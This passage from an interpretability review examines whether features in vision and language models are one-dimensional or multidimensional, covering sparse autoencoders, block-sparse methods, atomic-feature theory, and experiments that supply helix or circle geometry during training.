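Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave like this. In their experiments, SAEs kept subdividing hollow spheres, on which every point is equally far from the origin. When the distance also varied, as it does when a feature varies in intensity, the SAEs stopped improving at about two SAE features per dimension. This is probably because an SAE feature becomes active when a weighted sum passes a threshold. A strong activation pointing elsewhere can pass the threshold as easily as a weak one pointing the right way, so an SAE feature can no longer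 pick out a narrow range of directions. Engels and colleagues found this variation in intensity in real weekday and month features, which makes extreme subdivision less likely.

The frequency data also give little reason to expect the harmful case. Michaud and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 in SAEs for Google's Gemma models. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative. They also caution that SAE features may differ in frequency from the underlying properties. Heavy subdivision of a curve should produce features with almost identical directions, but the same Gemma SAEs contained few of these.

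### Replacing directions with blocks

Hindupur and others argued in 2025 that every tool of this kind embodies a hypothesis about how activations are composed. An SAE assumes that they are sums of a few directions. The block-sparse featurisers of Fel and colleagues assume instead that they are sums of points from a few small subspaces:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{g\in S} \mathbf{z}_g \mathbf{D}_g.$$

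Each block $\mathbf{D}_g$ contains several directions, and $\mathbf{z}_g$ lists how much of each to use. In two of the three versions, the method keeps only the blocks with the longest $\mathbf{z}_g$. The length of $\mathbf{z}_g$ measures how strongly a concept is present, and its direction can distinguish varieties of the concept. Using more directions within an active block does not count as using more features, so training does not favor splitting a circle into separate features for its arcs.

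Fel and colleagues first tried the method on artificial sums of circles, spheres, doughnut surfaces and other known shapes. A single block recovered a shape's contribution with an average $R^2$ between 0.93 and 0.97, depending on the version, compared with 0.53 for an SAE. Because the data matched the method's assumptions exactly, the test shows only that the method works when they hold. Those assumptions matter. MFA, a rival method that treats each activation as coming from one region instead of a sum of several, scored 0.38, and decoding its regions as a sum raised the score to 0.88.

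They then applied the method to DINOv3, a vision model from Meta. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave a shorter description length (the number of bits needed to specify an activation to a given accuracy) than single directions or blocks of other sizes. Much of the saving comes from needing fewer bits to identify which parts are active. Choosing 10 blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while choosing 40 directions out of 4,000 takes about 319. Any directions that tend to be active together would give a similar saving, whether or not they form a continuous shape.

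The other result is the basis for the claim in Fel, Kowal and Byun's *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that most concepts are multidimensional. It uses the stable rank, the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. A block scores 1 if it uses one direction and 16 if it uses sixteen equally. Even with 16 dimensions available, 32,000 blocks averaged about 3, and few scored above 4. If all scores lay between 1 and 4 with an average of 3, at most half could be below 2, so "most" is reasonable for these blocks.

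However, the score does not count the ways a concept varies. The curve block in InceptionV1 has a stable rank of about 3.4 if the slowest wave's 59% is split evenly between two directions, although orientation is a single quantity. The score also doesn't test whether a block is one feature as Engels and colleagues define it. Two independent features of equal strength in the same block would give a stable rank of 2. Because using extra directions within an active block isn't penalized, training may well put features that often occur together into the same block.

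Some of the blocks correspond to properties other than the usual examples of numbers and calendars. Fel and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional models of objects under a moving artificial sun. For all twelve, one block tracked the light reaching the object and another tracked its shadow. However, the first block tracked the light through its overall strength, which is a single number.

### Blocks in language models

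Dalili and Mahdavi developed a similar method for language models. They compared it with three types of SAE in GPT-2 small, using ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries and colours. For each family, they selected either one six-dimensional block from their method or up to six features from an SAE, then trained a linear classifier to identify which member of the family was present. The blocks gave 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the best SAE. However, the blocks' reconstruction was slightly worse, and a language model's written descriptions of the blocks predicted their activity less well than its descriptions of SAE features did.

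A block that separates the members of a family describes them more conveniently than a scattered set of SAE features does, but it can contain more than one concept. One block in GPT-2 small responded to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region. In Mistral 7B, by contrast, the averages for the twelve months formed a complete ring in calendar order within one block.

Neither study gives a figure for language models comparable to the average for DINOv3. Fel and colleagues suspect that their method would be a poor fit for language if applied directly, just as SAEs are a poor fit for curved features. So there is fair evidence that multidimensional descriptions suit a vision model, but we don't know how common multidimensional features are in language models.

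### The case for one-dimensional atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the opposing view that activations are built from a fixed set of one-dimensional features, which they call atoms. They prove that if such atoms exist and inputs combine them in enough ways, no smaller dictionary can describe the activations exactly without sometimes using at least twice as many features at once. They also prove that, under further conditions, even an SAE too small to hold every atom will recover the most common atoms. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the features that smaller SAEs find and add rarer ones.

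The tests used two models that turn whole texts into vectors, and SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in SAEs of size 4,096 had a close match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while the median for principal components was 1%. This stability is some evidence against the idea that SAE features are mostly arbitrary slices of curves, because a curve can be sliced in many equally good ways. But it doesn't rule out curves among the remaining features, or curves with natural divisions, such as the months of the year.

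Peng and colleagues explain the curves by correlations between the activations of separate features. For example, each month could have its own feature, with all twelve directions perpendicular. If 15 January activates only the January feature but 31 January also activates the February feature, the dates form a path that passes from one direction to the next and returns to its start. PCA would show this path as a ring. If each date activated only the feature for its own month, the twelve groups would be equally far apart and PCA would show no order.

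To test this explanation, researchers used only the activation strengths from an SAE with 131,072 features, not the features' directions. Twelve month-related features were enough to reproduce the ordered shape formed by all 366 dates. Eight colour features did the same for 374 colours. The researchers chose the features and decided which colours to keep after exploring the data, so these examples show that the explanation can work, but not how often it does.

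The examples also don't distinguish the two views. If the model had one circular feature for dates, an SAE would probably cover it with overlapping features for different parts of the year, and their activations would trace the same ring. The ten character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly reconstruct a curve. The proof that SAEs recover atoms doesn't settle this, because it assumes the strengths of active features vary freely over their whole range, whereas on a curve they depend on each other.

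Training larger SAEs could test which view is right. Peng and colleagues argue that related features have similar directions in small SAEs because each one includes part of a broader atom. A large enough SAE should learn that atom separately, leaving the other features with little in common. Consistent with this, they found that the median cosine similarity between the directions of features that detect the first letters of words beginning with "a" fell from 0.144 to 0.008 as the SAE grew from 32,768 to 131,072 features. The directions for the months should also become less similar if the months are atoms. If they are instead sections of a circle in a plane, neighbouring directions must remain similar however large the SAE becomes, and a larger SAE might divide the months further.

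Another test is to use prompts that name a month without a day, so that there is no neighbouring date to activate a second month. Karkada and colleagues found a month circle in Gemma 2 2B with such prompts. The atomic theory can still explain the circle if neighbouring months share other atoms, such as one for winter. In that case, removing the shared atoms should destroy the order while leaving the months distinguishable.

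How later layers use a representation is also evidence about whether it is one multidimensional feature or several separate ones. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B does not use positions between weekdays to represent the time of day, which fits separate weekday features. In Haiku, heads shift the whole character-count curve with one linear map, which fits a multidimensional feature better. The answer may therefore differ between concepts.

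### Interventions on whole blocks

Better reconstruction from blocks is evidence about how best to describe activations. It is evidence about whether the model uses the blocks only if changing a block as a unit changes the model's behavior in the way the block's geometry predicts.

Dalili and Mahdavi gave Mistral 7B repetitive prompts such as "The event happened in March. The event happened in" and deleted the part of the activation in the month block. The total probability of a month name coming next fell from 86.1% to 40.9%. The same procedure for weekdays reduced the probability of a weekday name from 90.0% to 45.2%. Deleting other blocks, or random subspaces of the same size, left the probability above 84% for months and 88% for weekdays.

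The model therefore depends on something in these blocks. But the measure sums the probabilities of all twelve months, so the result would be the same if the months were in a scrambled order or the block contained several separate features. Dalili and Mahdavi also added a vector from the month block to prompts about unrelated objects, which raised the probability of a month name from 5.6% to 78.7%. That vector was an average over months, so it was a single direction, and an ordinary SAE feature allows the same kind of edit.

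In the image generator SDXL, Fel and colleagues set one block to a series of positions while the model generated a pretzel, and the pretzel's shape changed. With blocks for hats and cups of coffee, nearby positions produced similar images. This shows that later layers respond to where the activation lies in a block as well as to how strong it is. It is weaker evidence that those layers use the arrangement of positions, because small changes to an activation usually produce small changes in an image.

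A stronger test would rotate every month's representation by the same angle within Mistral's month block. If the model uses the ring as a unit, a twelfth of a turn should move each answer forward by one month, including from December to January.

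## Training models with the geometry supplied

Most of the evidence so far comes from models that have already been trained, so it doesn't settle why training produced a particular shape. Changing the training is a more direct test. If arranging numbers in a helix helps a network add, a network given the helix early in training should learn addition sooner, and one given a wrong shape should benefit less.

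Faster learning with the shape supplied would show that the shape is useful, but ordinary training might still produce it for another reason. Evidence about why the shape arises has to come from ordinary training on the task. If that training improves performance without changing the shape, pressure to do the task well probably didn't cause the shape.

The extra training signal might also help regardless of its content. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella, 2026) shows that training on an additional task can improve generalisation partly through the noise it adds to the weight updates. If every smooth or low-dimensional target helped, this kind of regularisation would be a likelier explanation than the specific geometry supplied.

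### Right and wrong groupings in modular addition

In *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, Howe (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 97 with an extra loss that pulled the internal states of some examples together and pushed others apart. A companion paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (2026), added two more ways of grouping the examples. The table shows how many runs generalised within 50,000 epochs.

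| Examples pulled together | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|
| None (no extra loss) | 10 of 10 |
| Same sum | 22 of 30 |
| Same difference | 14 of 15 |
| Same pair with the numbers swapped | 15 of 15 |
| Numbers in the same bands of ten | 1 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |

Differences modulo 97 require the same waves as sums, but bands of ten do not fit them. A network can easily learn the bands, yet training on them blocked generalisation almost as completely as training on random groups did, so the content of the extra loss mattered.

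The evidence that the right grouping helps is weaker. Every run without the extra loss generalised, and grouping by sum shortened the typical run only at the highest of three strengths, by about 20%. The swapped pairs gave a median speedup of 2.7 times. But the fastest runs also held the total size of the weights fixed, and at the best size, training without grouping was just as fast. Howe's loss specifies only which examples belong together, not how the groups should be arranged, so it can't test whether order matters.

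### Pulling numbers onto a helix

In *Manifold Pretraining Engineering*, Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) specified the whole arrangement. They trained small language models on web text, with one addition problem at the end of each sequence. Every number up to 999 was a single token, so the input did not show that 47 is 4 tens and 7 units. The target arrangement assigned each number a point on a helix with periods 2, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000.

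The extra loss was $1-\mathrm{CKA}$, where CKA (centred kernel alignment) compares two arrangements of the same items:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H,F)=\frac{\langle K_H,K_F\rangle}{\lVert K_H\rVert\,\lVert K_F\rVert}.$$

$K_H$ is the table of dot products between the model's number vectors after centring, and $K_F$ is the same table for the target points. The loss is zero when the two arrangements differ only by a shift, a rotation or a uniform change of size.

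Suppose the target places the four seasons in order around a circle, a quarter turn apart. A model with this arrangement has a loss of 0. The loss is 0.18 if each season has its own perpendicular direction, and 0.5 if summer and autumn swap places on the circle. A circle in the wrong order is therefore further from the target than an arrangement with no order.

Hong and colleagues applied the loss to the tokens of the numbers being added, between 5% and 40% of the way through training. The table shows accuracy on unseen sums, averaged over all of training, with each version at its best learning rate.

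| Parameters | Without the helix | With the helix |
|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 18.4% | 69.9% |
| 190 million | 29.1% | 78.5% |
| 505 million | 24.4% | 77.4% |

With four times as much training, the smallest model reached 90% accuracy without the helix, and the helix's advantage in average accuracy shrank to 16.5 points. The helix therefore mainly made learning faster. An early checkpoint of OLMo-2-7B, an open language model with published intermediate versions, reached 90% accuracy on addition about five times sooner when fine-tuned with the helix.

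The target could have helped by giving the model information about particular answers. To check this, Hong and colleagues excluded 15 numbers from the fine-tuning problems. The helix raised accuracy on sums containing those numbers by 13.1 points, and by 8.4 points when the extra loss also excluded them.

Applying the loss throughout training gave an average accuracy 18 points lower than applying it only in the early window. In fine-tuning, the helix lowered accuracy in all four sizes of OLMo-2 once the model could solve about 80% of the problems without it.

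### Which parts of the helix help

Giving each number another number's place on the helix removed the benefit. In the 53-million-parameter model, at a common learning rate, the correct helix added 62.0 points and the shuffled one subtracted 1.8. With more arithmetic in the training text, the changes were +32.4 and −23.6 points. As the seasons example suggests, a shuffled target is wrong rather than neutral, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show how much a neutral regulariser would help.

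They also fine-tuned OLMo-2 towards targets that kept only some properties of the helix. The table shows the percentage-point change in addition accuracy at checkpoints trained on 42 billion tokens.

| Target | 1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Full helix | +29.5 | +10.8 |
| A separate direction for each tens digit and units digit | +10.0 | +3.6 |
| Compact groups by remainder and tens digit, with no set shape | +7.3 | +4.1 |
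| Only the straight line and the circle of period 100 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Helix with noise that scatters the remainder groups | −2.4 | −5.4 |

The target that combines a line with a period-100 circle is smooth, low-dimensional and in the right order, but it didn't help, which counts against the idea that any target with those properties would. However, it isn't a neutral control, because the loss penalises whatever the target leaves out, including the shorter-period circles that the model had begun to form.

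Much of the gain did not require an ordered shape. In the code with one direction per digit, 3 is as far from 4 as from 8. When Hong and colleagues trained models from scratch on two-digit sums, this code gave roughly 75% to 85% of the helix's benefit. A linear readout can recover nearly the whole helix from the digit directions, so later layers could still have used the helix's waves, but the numbers did not have to be in order beforehand. Splitting numbers into single-digit tokens helped about as much as the best target, and adding a helix then made little difference, so the helix had mostly supplied place value.

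Weekdays give better evidence that order helps. The target applied to OLMo-2-7B's state just before the answer. A circle in calendar order raised accuracy by 32.6 points, while seven equally distant clusters raised it by 0.9. A circle with the days scrambled lowered it by 30.4 points. However, each test question had a counterpart in training with the same day and an equivalent offset, such as 3 days instead of 10, which made the test easier. On a stricter test, every version stayed near chance.

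### Where a supplied shape did not help

When OLMo-2-7B learned three operations at once, the helix raised accuracy on addition and subtraction by 12 to 21 points and lowered it on multiplication by 11 to 12. This fits a functional explanation, because adding a fixed number moves every point on the helix in the same way and multiplying does not. Logarithmic spacing did not help multiplication on problems in the training format, although the same reasoning predicts that it should, since multiplying numbers adds their logarithms. At full strength, every target shape lowered multiplication accuracy on those problems, so part of the drop probably comes from imposing any shape at all.

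Hong and colleagues also imposed hand-made shapes on 36 kinds of concept at two checkpoints. Only ten of the 72 combinations showed a robust gain, and in eight of those the target shape already implied the answers. The other two were numbers and months. Imposing a circle on the month names raised accuracy by 21.6 points at the later checkpoint but had almost no effect at the earlier one, where the model could hardly do the task. The model closely adopted the target shape in every run, so weak training can't explain the failures. However, accuracy in many domains was already near zero or near perfect, which left little chance of detecting an effect.

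The helix also gave little or no benefit without training. Moving a trained model's number states onto the ideal helix raised accuracy by at most two points. Moving them to the position of a wrong number cut one OLMo-2-7B checkpoint's accuracy from 49% to 2%. The model clearly takes its inputs from these directions, but making the shape more regular helps only if the later layers can adapt to it during training.

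### Fine-tuning on geometry without the answers

Todd and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two tasks by training small sets of added weights, known as LoRAs, while keeping the original weights frozen. They trained one version on the correct outputs and another using only a loss that pulled internal states towards an ideal shape, with no answers in the training signal.

The first task used month questions with offsets of up to 95 months. This model adds months in base 10, so the target at layer 18 was a set of circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 for the starting month and the offset. The model was trained only on questions where the month's number plus the offset was at most 24, then tested on sums up to 96.

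The second task was predicting line breaks, for which Claude 3.5 Haiku compares a character count with the line width. Todd and colleagues first searched Llama for a similar count. A linear probe worked best at layer 5 ($R^2$ of 0.86), where the average activations for each count formed a helix-like curve that three principal components captured almost fully. They used an ideal helix as the target. The error is the average distance, in characters, between the predicted and correct breaks.

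| Training target | Month accuracy | Line-break error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 13.5 |
| Correct outputs | 71.9% | 4.6 |
| Ideal circles or helix | 73.3% | 7.3 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 60.5% | 8.4 |
| The numerical value itself, read by a probe | 45.9% | 7.9 |
| The model's own arrangement, enlarged | 61.9% | 9.0 |
| Ideal shape in randomly chosen directions | 28.4% | 10.6 |

For calendar months, training on geometry alone worked as well as training on the correct answers. The two figures come from each method's best configuration. When Todd and colleagues instead chose the configurations using a separate range of sums, both methods scored 62.8%. Scrambling the values' positions on the circles reduced accuracy to 10.2%, so regularisation alone can't explain the gain.

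Compared with other targets, the ideal shape added a moderate amount for months and little for line breaks. On months, a straight line gave about two thirds of the circles' gain. The circle of period 2, which only separates odd numbers from even ones, reached 63.0% by itself. For line breaks, training a probe's output to equal the character count gave about 90% of the helix's improvement. Most of the gain seems to arise because any correctly labelled target teaches the model to represent the right quantity more clearly.

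The tidied coordinates do not account for most of the improved models' advantage. When Todd and colleagues copied them into the original model, month accuracy rose only to 37.3% and line-break error fell only to 12.9. For months, copying the 16 directions in which the two models differed most raised accuracy to 68.9%. Those directions mainly encoded the sum of the month and the offset, which the geometric loss had not targeted. Training the model to represent its inputs more cleanly had therefore also improved how it represented their sum.

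In the line-breaking experiments, the helix training took place in three probe directions, and removing these had little effect on the original model at widths up to 150 characters. The original model does depend on the three leading principal components, but imposing an ideal helix there hardly helped, leaving an error of 13.2. The helix was therefore most useful as a training target in directions that the original model barely needed at those widths, so the improvement is poor evidence that the model had been computing with that particular helix.

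### Whether practice on a task creates the shape

Training Llama on month answers sharpened its base-10 circles for the sum. Their fit to ideal circles rose by an average of 0.23 in $R^2$, compared with about 0.04 for other periods. The origin claim predicts this sharpening, but the circles were already present, so the experiment shows only that the task can strengthen them.

Line breaking gave nearly the opposite result. Task training cut the error by about two thirds, but the fit of the count curve to an ideal helix rose only from 0.69 to 0.73. Geometry training raised the fit to 0.93 but reduced the error less. This is evidence against the idea that better line breaking requires a more perfect helix. It is weaker evidence about why the curve first formed, because the original curve may already have been good enough. The largest gains came when there were only one to three earlier lines,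 so the main difficulty may have been inferring the line width rather than counting characters.

Checkpoints from OLMo-2-7B's original training suggest that the geometry developed earlier than the ability to calculate with the concepts it represents. Hong and colleagues measured how well a linear readout could recover the target coordinates for several concepts, including numbers and months. The readouts reached half their final quality within 21 billion tokens. The ability to answer questions such as "three months after March" reached its halfway point between 84 and 210 billion tokens for numbers and after at least 630 billion for months.

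That delay makes month arithmetic an unlikely reason for the early calendar geometry, but it doesn't rule out an earlier use, such as predicting which words appear in text about winter. The measurement also reflects information about order more than any exact shape, since readouts designed for the wrong shapes often did almost as well.

Practice at addition can apparently preserve a clean number helix, even though the same amount of ordinary training does not produce one. Hong and colleagues excluded some three-digit numbers from every arithmetic problem but left them in the web text. Models trained with an extra loss that gave these numbers helix positions could add them, but lost the ability soon after the extra loss ended, as further training overwrote the positions. For numbers that did appear in problems, the helix lasted. In one run, its CKA with the target helix was still 0.94 at the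 end of training, long after the extra loss had ended, compared with 0.62 in a model trained without that loss.
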